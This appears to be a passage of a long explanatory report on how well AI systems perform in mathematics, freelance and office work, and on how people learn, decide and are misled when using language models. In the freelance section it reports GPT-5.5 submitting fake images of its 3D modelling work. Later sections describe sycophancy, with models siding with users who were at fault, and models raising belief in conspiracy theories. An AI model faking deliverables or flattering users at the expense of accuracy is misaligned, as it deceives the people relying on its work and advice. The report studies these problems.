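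Aaronson and Mowshowitz draw a very different lesson. At dinner the night before the announcement, someone asked Aaronson whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years away, and he warned against being sure. He now asks how much longer "anything" that people take for granted will last. Mowshowitz tells readers to update their expectations and quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that sceptics could dismiss the earlier famous problems AI solved as ones that had simply turned out to be easy for AI. They can't say this about the Riemann hypothesis, he argues, because people had named it in advance, for decades, as the problem whose solution by AI would signal dangerously advanced AI.

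That is a good argument against anyone who thought AI was solving only easy mathematics. It doesn't show that progress in mathematics will spread to other fields, and Yudkowsky's own prediction covers only things "you can definitely test". Marcus would accept much of that. They disagree about how much important work can be tested this way. Yudkowsky thinks AI research can be, so he expects AI to speed up its own improvement, and almost everything else could follow from that.

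Forecasts are a poor guide to which of them is right. According to Williams, superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, had given a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize Problem would be solved by the end of the year. Claude did worse, giving a 0.05% chance for a 40-day window. After the proof, bettors put the chance that P versus NP would be settled before 2028 above 50%, up from 5% a week earlier. Mowshowitz considers this an overreaction.

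### A proof that nobody understands

A different complaint from many mathematicians is that nobody can yet explain the proof. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that people should be able to share a proof, understand it and gain insight from it. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects that no human being can reasonably claim to understand the proof or be responsible for it. The association also doubted that any mathematician could confirm the proof with full certainty, but it wrote that before the Lean community had finished checking it.

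Tao (2026) warned in September that a mainly AI-generated solution might spoil a problem as a source of further advances. Mathematicians value hard problems partly for the ideas that solving them requires, and a bare answer removes much of the reason to look for those ideas. Sometimes the ideas emerge afterwards. Human experts have already worked through the October result on the weaker hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Aaronson expects that working through the full proof will take years, while Alpöge expects someone to simplify it massively soon.

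Claude did far better at writing a proof that a program could check than at explaining the same proof to people. Its 17.4 million lines of Lean passed every check, but its co-author thought the 250,000 pages of English too unreadable to publish. Alpöge found that Theorem 1 of the English version began by establishing that a number other than one half is either greater or less than one half. Lean can check whether an argument is complete, but a good explanation leaves most of the argument out, and only a reader can judge whether it leaves out the right parts. This is one case, and perhaps nobody could explain so long an argument briefly after four days. Whether people understand the proof is also separate from whether it is right, and doesn't tell us whether the model could manage a project.

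Choosing what to prove is also hard to check. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), the mathematician David Bessis describes one of his best theorems as shockingly easy to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to state. Lean can check that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not whether those definitions are fruitful.

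### Freelance work

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) is probably the best evidence on work that no program can grade. It consists of 240 real projects from the freelancing site Upwork, in 23 fields such as architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The AI agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver finished work. Human judges compare the agent's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the index.

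| Date | System | Projects with acceptable work |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, high effort | 41.3% |

Out of 240 projects, the number of acceptable results rose from six to about 99. Chance can't explain that rise, since the margin of error on the latest score is about six percentage points either way. Some of the improvement came from outside the models. In July the testers added a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 per project, against $50 for the others, and it attempted only 218 of the 240 projects. It would still have come first, with 14.6%,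 if it had failed the other 22.

The testers also tried replacing the human judges with AI. The AI judges ranked the systems in roughly the right order but gave GPT-5.5 nearly three times the score that people did, so people would have rejected about two in three of the projects the AI judges approved. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of its work, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its shape. For now, an AI judge is a poor substitute for a proof checker on this kind of work, both for selecting good results and for assigning rewards.

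Because a person still has to inspect the work, a modest success rate may save nothing. The projects were worth about $600 each on average. Suppose that an AI attempt costs $150, that inspecting it costs $50, and that the client hires a professional whenever the AI fails. If the AI succeeds with probability p, the expected cost is

$150 + $50 + (1 − p) × $600

At Fable 5's success rate of 16.1%, the expected cost is $703, which is more than hiring the professional in the first place. At Fable 5.2's 41.3%, it is $552. Using AI breaks even when it succeeds one time in three, so under these assumptions, in four months it went from losing the client money to saving a little. Steady progress on hard-to-check work can therefore have almost no economic effect for a long time and then start to matter quite suddenly.

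### Judgement and office work

Freelance projects come with a written brief that defines much of what counts as good work. METR, the group that measures time horizons, has also tested models on tasks that require more judgement. Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation, and are improving on hard-to-score tasks. The models still have a long way to go on some of these, such as designing useful tests of AI and scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, who had expected such a gap, was not surprised.

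Epoch AI, a research institute, tested AI models on office tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather the background information themselves and use the same kinds of tools as the staff. In February, an Epoch researcher had tried to automate his own job, and AI failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that by October the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against standards meant for human work. In the next round, Hong found that even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of the standard for an employee.

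A score of 65% doesn't mean Epoch could hand over 65% of its work. If a research plan meets 13 of its 20 requirements, someone has to find the seven it misses, and that may take nearly as long as writing the plan.

### How much has carried over

The best score on the Remote Labor Index, which tests freelance work, rose more than sixteenfold in the 13 months when LLMs went from olympiad problems to proving the Riemann hypothesis. Chess programs, by contrast, kept getting stronger after Deep Blue's win in 1997 without getting better at anything else. If the Riemann proof were a similarly narrow success, freelance scores should have stayed low while the mathematics improved. Their rise counts heavily against the view that recent progress is confined to work a program can check.

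It is weaker evidence that training on mathematics caused the improvement, because labs also train models directly on documents, spreadsheets and computer use, and have improved the harnesses. The gap between Fable 5.2 and Astra also suggests that other factors matter, because Astra is very strong in other respects but completed only half as many freelance projects. A lab could test this by giving one copy of a pretrained model reinforcement learning on mathematics and code alone, and comparing its performance on freelance projects with that of a copy given no reinforcement learning.

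Models have improved quickly in work where a client can describe the desired result in advance and recognise it on delivery, even if no program can check it. They are further behind in work that includes deciding what is worth producing, and the results suggest that progress there will be slow. Some AI research requires such decisions, such as designing a useful evaluation or choosing a research direction, and the results may take months to judge. Other parts are easier to test. An AI system can check whether a change to the training code makes a model learn faster, and reinforcement learning can reward it for finding such a change. Yudkowsky's forecast that AI will get very good at improving AI therefore depends on how much progress a lab can make when AI does the testable work and people do the rest.

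## Where language models help people think

The freelance tests measure what an AI agent can finish by itself, but most people ask an LLM a question, read the answer and then use it. How much the model helps them depends on how well they perform with it and on what they can still do later without it. Randomised trials have measured both and found that a large gain while people have AI can come with a loss once it is gone. Nearly all these trials used models from 2023 to 2025, so they are better evidence about how people use AI than about what current models can do.

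### Answers and hints

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known school trial. In autumn 2023, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a large high school in Turkey practised mathematics over four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised without AI, another had a plain chatbot running GPT-4, and a third had a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints without revealing the answer. Everyone then took an exam without AI.

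KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students who practised with a plain chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than those without AI, but scored 17% worse on the exam, which is like getting 50 instead of 60. Students who practised with an AI tutor solved 127% more practice problems correctly and did about as well on the exam as those without AI.

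The difference is whether the student or the AI does the step that the exam will test. A student who asks a chatbot to solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0 can copy "x = 2 or x = 3" without practising anything. A tutor that asks which two numbers multiply to 6 and add to 5 leaves that step to the student. But the tutor's users learned no more than students who had no AI, so it only prevented the harm. Its hints also drew on teachers' advice, so the trial can't separate the benefit of withholding answers from the benefit of better information.

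Harvard physics students learned about twice as much with a GPT-4 tutor as they did in class, according to Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course* (2024). *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025) describes the trial, which Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues ran with 194 students in autumn 2023. Each student had one lesson with the tutor and another in class, and half the group started with the tutor while the other half started in class. The comparison was demanding because students in Kestin's classes already work on problems together before he explains anything.

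Kestin gave the tutor the same exercises and feedback notes he used in class. KQED reports that he also instructed it to make students try a problem before it revealed the answer. The trial covered only two lessons and measured learning soon afterwards, so it doesn't show how much the students remembered by the end of the course.

Newer results from a university course on mathematical proof resemble the Turkish ones. *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026) found that students who received an AI assistant early scored 2.7 points higher on homework but did no better on the exams. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) adds that students who used a chatbot more went on to score lower on exams. Those students had started with less confidence in their ability, so the chatbot may not have been the cause.

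### What students do with ordinary ChatGPT

Few students use a tutor designed by a researcher. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) tested ordinary ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o, with 211 students at Middlebury College in spring 2025. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. Half could use AI. All of them then took a test without it. A week later, they took another test and wrote another essay, again without AI.

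Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test. That is 0.28 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 61st percentile. Some of this gain may not be real, because students in the AI group broke the test rules more often. Leaving out those who admitted it cuts the effect to 0.15 standard deviations. On the test a week later, nobody broke the rules, and the gap was 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time.

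Contractor and Reyes then read the chat logs to see how the students had used AI. The table shows the difference, in standard deviations, between each group and the students who had no AI.

| Use of ChatGPT | Share of users | Essay written with AI | Test the same day | Essay a week later | Test a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To explain things | 61% | +0.09 | +0.34 | +0.23 | +0.24 |
| To do the writing | 9% | +1.50 | +0.29 | −0.14 | −0.24 |
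| Both | 27% | +0.89 | +0.58 | +0.25 | +0.28 |

The students who had ChatGPT write for them handed in by far the best essays, but a week later their advantage was gone. There were only about seven of them, and they chose to use it this way, so the pattern is suggestive at most, though it fits what other trials have found. Contractor and Reyes collected six experiments in which researchers steered some learners towards working with AI instead of having it do the work. In four of them, including the Turkish trial, those learners scored higher on later tests, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In another, written advice reduced how often students pasted in questions but didn't improve their exam results.

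A simplified version of Contractor and Reyes's model of learning helps to explain the pattern:

knowledge gained = effort × knowledge per unit of effort

Good explanations from AI might help a student learn 20% more per unit of effort. But if the student also lets AI do the writing and puts in half the effort, they learn 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 times as much as without AI, or 40% less.

The experiment probably favoured AI in one respect, because nearly everyone used most of the 35 minutes. Students who saved time on writing spent it on reading, whereas at home they could stop early. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examined millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform and concluded that generative AI had reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and the knowledge they gained from them. It compared kinds of problems instead of assigning AI at random, so it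 is weaker evidence of cause, but it covers almost three years of real study.

Contractor and Reyes estimate that AI improved learning by an average of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 other experiments. Some purpose-built tutors do better. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), English school students who revised science with a tutor called Medly scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than those who revised as usual, but 31% of the students dropped out before the final test, more of them from the comparison group. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on questions from the GRE, an American entrance test for graduate study. It counted gains as equivalent if they were within 0.25 standard deviations of each other. That margin is larger than the 0.19 average, so the AI and human tutors could still differ by enough to matter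 to a student.

### Consultants and the jagged frontier

Students usually find out from an exam whether AI helped them, but professionals may never learn that a recommendation was wrong. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some had access to GPT-4, and some had access to GPT-4 and brief training in how to use it.

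About half of the consultants worked through 18 tasks in developing a new shoe, such as suggesting ideas and writing a press release. The researchers had checked that GPT-4 was good at these tasks. The other consultants had to advise a company on which of its brands had the most potential. The researchers had designed this task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without human guidance. The spreadsheet seemed complete but pointed to the wrong brand, and consultants could identify the right one only by carefully reading interviews with company insiders.

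| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand task: right recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand task: score for coherence | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Brand task: minutes taken | 38 | 31 | 26 |

On the brand task, consultants with AI finished sooner than those without it, and their advice was more coherent but more often wrong. A manager who judged the advice by how well it read would have preferred the worse recommendations. The consultants who were trained to use the AI did worst, though the gap between them and the untrained AI users could be due to chance.

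The researchers call the boundary of what AI can do "jagged" because tasks that look equally hard to a person can lie on opposite sides of it. They designed the brand task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong, so the 19-point average loss doesn't measure how often AI misleads consultants in ordinary work. A current model might well read the interviews correctly. The boundary has moved a long way since 2023, but users still can't tell where it is, and what they learned from an older model may no longer apply.

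### Programmers who thought they were faster

Experts can misjudge AI even on work they know well. From February to June 2025, METR asked 16 experienced programmers to list 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

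The developers accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions, so they spent time reading and discarding the rest. They also had far more knowledge of their projects than the model did. The result is weak evidence about beginners or unfamiliar code, and the models tested are now old.

METR (2026) started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten people from the original group now took 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, and their interval also included zero. METR thinks programmers probably are faster with AI now, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much faster. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their tasks without AI, even for $50 an hour, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for that reason.

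A trial can badly underestimate how much time AI saves if programmers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a programmer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would save 80% of the time on three of them and nothing on the other seven. AI would save 24% of the total time, but if the programmer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

METR has tried other methods, and each has its own bias. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents were also asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers were only 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can overstate value because people use AI for extras they wouldn't otherwise make, such as an interactive chart of their data. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains, perhaps because they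 knew how badly programmers had misjudged their own speed in 2025.

Speed also doesn't measure what programmers understand when they finish. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variation on noughts and crosses as a web page. Half used an agent that edited their code directly. The rest used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1.

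The students who used the agent finished faster and made fewer mistakes. But they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower, a large gap, on questions about their own code. Everyone then had to add features using only the chatbot. The agent group did slightly better, because they started from a more complete program. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

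### Conversations about conspiracy theories

One surprising success was in changing people's minds. In "Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI" (2024), the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. The participants described the theory and the evidence that convinced them, then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo. The model argued against the theory with some participants and discussed an unrelated subject with the rest.

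Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, for example from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, and the effect hadn't faded two months later. About a quarter of the participants no longer believed their theory. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

The model could respond to each person's own reasons, which a leaflet can't do. Someone who thinks the World Trade Center must have been demolished, because burning jet fuel doesn't melt steel, can learn that steel loses about half its strength at around 600°C, far below its melting point. In later experiments, Costello and colleagues found that the effect largely disappeared when they told the model to persuade people without using facts or evidence.

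Language models can persuade people of false claims as well as true ones. In a study from January 2026, Costello, Pennycook, Rand and others had GPT-4o discuss conspiracy theories with 2,724 Americans who were unsure about them. When the model argued for a theory, it raised belief about as much as it lowered belief when it argued against one. OpenAI's safeguards did little to prevent this, and participants rated the model more positively when it promoted the theory.

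People evidently respond to specific, relevant evidence, but few can tell during a chat whether it is true. Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and a second, corrective conversation reversed the new beliefs. So the benefit in the 2024 trial depended on researchers telling the model to argue for the truth, an instruction participants had no way to check.

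### Where medical knowledge got lost

A model can also have the right knowledge but fail to convey it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios between August and October 2024, including one about a young man with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while the others used whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or their own knowledge.

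When the researchers gave the models the whole scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than people without an LLM. They were also no better than people without an LLM at choosing what to do, which was less surprising because the models on their own chose the right action only 56.3% of the time.

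The conversation logs show where the knowledge about conditions went.

| Model | Given the full scenario | Named a relevant condition in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, the models named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, or 72% as often as they did with the full scenario. Participants then gave one in their final answers only about half as often as the models had mentioned one:

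0.95 × 0.72 × 0.50 ≈ 0.34

Part of the loss before the model's answer occurred because people left out information. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and in nine of those the participant never supplied the rest. The models also made mistakes. When two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

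The second loss came when participants chose among the suggestions. Models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of them were correct. Of the conditions participants listed in their answers, 39% were correct, so they chose hardly better than chance.

Doctors ask questions to learn what patients don't know to mention. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients in which the referral letter and the patient's account were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis in 66 cases. A patient with a headache doesn't know that a stiff neck matters, so a useful chatbot has to ask about it. The paper proposes testing chatbots on whether they ask such questions before giving advice.

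Participants in Bean and colleagues' trial acted out scenarios and weren't ill themselves, and all three models are now old. Newer models may well ask better questions. The trial's strongest evidence is that neither the models' scores on medical exam questions nor their conversations with another LLM playing the patient were a good guide to how well people did with them. A company that reports only such tests hasn't shown that its chatbot helps patients.

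### A mathematician's routine

Najib Idrissi, a mathematician at Université Paris Cité, can describe a problem to an LLM exactly and judge its answer. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) writes that he uses LLMs a great deal in his research to find references and counterexamples, explain unfamiliar mathematics, write code and attempt proofs. They have also helped him return to years of notes on ideas he had put off.

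When a model produces a promising argument, he asks two or three other models to find flaws in it, then reads it critically himself. He doesn't treat their agreement as confirmation, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. Three models that each miss 20% of errors would together miss only 0.8% (0.2³) if their misses were independent, but 20% if they always missed the same errors.

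Idrissi finds that a model can surround one serious mistake with a lot of sensible mathematics, and that polished writing makes the mistake harder to notice. He is much less impressed by how models explain mathematics, and hasn't seen them build theories in a sustained way very much. He follows the mathematician Pavel Etingof's advice to young colleagues to use the tools but understand the result well enough to explain it.

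This is one person's account, with no comparison group, and METR's programmers also sincerely reported gains that they had not made. Idrissi's best evidence is his routine, which would catch many of the errors that the consultants missed. The routine is slow, and it works only because he can do much of the mathematics himself.

### What the successful uses have in common

People kept what they had learned when they did the part of the work they wanted to get better at. The tool doesn't have to require this, since most of the Middlebury students used ordinary ChatGPT for explanations without anyone telling them to. A tool that does require it matters more for people who would otherwise take the answer, as many of the Turkish students did.

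People's ability to check a model's work can also affect what they learn from it. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 trial by the economist David Autor and colleagues in which patent lawyers drafted documents with an AI assistant. Senior lawyers later did better work even without it, but junior ones did not. One plausible reason is that senior lawyers can tell which of the assistant's changes are improvements and learn from those. But expertise doesn't always bring this advantage. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that adults with less education kept a modest gain immediately after AI was removed, while the gain for better-educated adults was too small to distinguish from chance.

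Being able to check an AI's answer is also not enough by itself. The consultants could read the interviews, and 84% of those without AI got the answer right, but many of those given a fluent AI answer apparently stopped checking the interviews. Idrissi avoids this by being more suspicious of an AI's argument than of one from a colleague whose work he knows.

Users who can't check a model's answers depend on whoever designed the system. The people discussing conspiracy theories were better off because researchers had set up the model to argue for the truth. Similarly, a patient needs a chatbot that asks about symptoms they haven't mentioned and recommends one clear course of action instead of listing possibilities.

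Competition may not reward companies for building tools that help people think. The students in Balepur and colleagues' study said they understood their code less well with the agent, but they still preferred it because it was quick and easy. A company that measures satisfaction would keep the agent. To notice the loss of understanding, it would have to test its users again later without AI, and almost no customer is asking for that.

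## Where language models mislead people

People can like a tool that leaves them with false beliefs or weaker skills. With LLMs this happens in four main ways. Models state falsehoods as facts, models flatter their users, people accept wrong answers they could have caught, and people stop practising skills they still need. A more accurate model won't necessarily fix the last two problems, because they come from how people respond to it.

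### Why models make things up

Language models can present false statements as fact, which researchers call hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Hallucinations can be expensive. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting research that cited invented court cases.

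Part of the explanation lies in pretraining. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn it from millions of examples, but nothing else about a stranger predicts their birthday. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a true statement with the easier job of judging whether a given statement is true, and prove that, roughly,

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging

A model with no information about a person's birthday can only guess whether a given date is correct, so it will be wrong half the time. Nearly all the birthdays it generates will also be wrong.

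The proof also uses an idea from Alan Turing to estimate how often this happens. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds and 20 of them were the only one of their species, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

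Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined give that answer no credit. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and taking off t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. If a right answer earns one point and the model is right with probability p, its expected score is

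p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. "I don't know" scores zero in every column of this table.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | t = 0.5 (lose 1) | t = 0.75 (lose 3) | t = 0.9 (lose 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

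If a test doesn't penalise wrong answers, a model asked for someone's birthday will score higher on average by guessing a random date than by saying "I don't know". But public tests are only partly to blame for this guessing. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" comes mostly from researchers at OpenAI, and a developer can penalise wrong answers in its own training, however public leaderboards score them.

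### Error rates in 2026

Some testers now penalise mistakes. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and business. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the t = 0.5 rule. The table shows the shares of wrong and missing answers, calculated from the published scores, and both models' scores under other penalties.

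| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong | about 22% | about 5% |
| Partial or no answer | about 10% | about 37% |
| Score with no penalty | 68 | 59 |
| Score losing 1 per mistake | 46 | 54 |
| Score losing 9 per mistake | about −130 | about 18 |

Claude answers more questions correctly, but Gemini is much better at declining to answer when it would otherwise be wrong. Which one is better depends on how much harm a mistake does. The comparison is a little unfair to Claude, because a model told that a wrong answer would lose it nine points might guess less. Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers as a share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined to answer, so Claude's rate of about 69% doesn't mean that 69% of its answers are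 false.

Models have improved a lot on this measure. When the test first appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The current version is harder because the testers removed questions that had become too easy.

Newer models don't always give fewer wrong answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that Mythos 5.1 declines to answer less often than Mythos 5 did, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones. An earlier Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, was more cautious on a hard multilingual test, where it said it was unsure 55% of the time and answered wrongly 12% of the time (*Honesty & Hallucinations*).

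OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol in conversations where users had reported a mistake. That test favours new models, since OpenAI chose conversations in which its older ones had failed. In another test, OpenAI gave the models a task that needed web search when the search tool was unavailable. Sol left the problem unmentioned ten times as often as Astra did.

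### Answers about the news

Many assistants search the web before they answer, which should help with rare or recent facts. The largest study of how well this works is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union ran with the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, in 20%. ChatGPT, for example, named Francis as the current pope after his death.

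Sourcing caused more problems than accuracy did. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than double the rate of any other assistant, largely because it cited sources badly. A true answer could still count as a failure if the linked article didn't support it. The reviewers worked for organisations that compete with these assistants for readers, but their complaints are specific enough for others to check.

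The assistants were already improving. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% to 37% since the BBC's first study, according to the EBU and BBC report. The journalists tested free versions from mid-2025, so the results are weak evidence of how the assistants perform in December 2026. Running the same questions again would show how much the newer models and better search tools have helped.

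### Taking the user's side

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models, including GPT-4o, endorsed users' actions on average 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the poster to be at fault in all of these posts, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

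Strangers on Reddit may be harsher than friends, so the gap between AI and ordinary human advice could be smaller than the comparison with Reddit suggests. But the models also endorsed 47% of statements about plainly bad behaviour, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

Three experiments then tested how advice that takes people's side affects them. Some participants received such advice, and others received advice that didn't take their side. The percentages compare the two groups.

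| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with warm or neutral wording | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, with advice labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict from their own lives, in a live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

In the live chat, the agreeable model raised people's belief that they were right by about one point on a seven-point scale and lowered their willingness to make amends by half a point. The effect was modest, but it came from a single eight-round conversation. Neither the wording nor the label made a clear difference, so telling people that advice comes from an AI probably won't protect them. The agreeable model also mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain its effect. The researchers measured people's intentions straight afterwards, not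 whether they later apologised.

Participants rated the agreeable advice about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use the model again, according to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint. Training on people's approval can turn a small preference like this into a strong habit. Suppose that raters choose the agreeable reply over the frank one 55% of the time. A standard reward model then gives the agreeable reply a higher reward by

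ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20

If raters slightly prefer the agreeable reply, giving it a reward 0.20 higher than the alternative, reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of that reply by e^(0.20/β), where β controls how strongly the training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 7.4, so a model that used to give each reply half the time would now give the agreeable one 88% of the time.

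In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. The company said a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the training signals that kept flattery in check.

Developers now test for sycophancy before release. Anthropic reports a marked improvement from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, and in its audit it found Mythos 5.1 less sycophantic than earlier models. But another Claude model played the users and judged the replies, and the audit measured excessive praise, agreement and apology, which isn't quite what Cheng and colleagues measured. Mythos 5.1 also scored worse than Mythos 5 on being dismissive or moralising. Contradicting people more doesn't necessarily make a model a better adviser, because the user is sometimes right.

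### Accepting a wrong answer

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people immediately say 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave puzzles of this kind to 1,372 people in three experiments. Participants could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly.

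In the first experiment, people without the AI assistant solved about 46% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 25 percentage points more when its answers were right, and 15 points fewer, or about 31%, when they were wrong. Having the assistant also made people more confident, even when it had misled them. Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny, overriding both their intuition and their own reasoning.

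"Surrender" makes it sound foolish, but relying on a source that is usually right can be sensible. If the assistant is right with probability q, the average change in score is

25q − 15(1 − q)

which is positive whenever q is above 37.5%. An assistant that was right 95% of the time would raise scores by 23 points. The worrying part is that people could have checked these answers in a few seconds with simple arithmetic, and many didn't.

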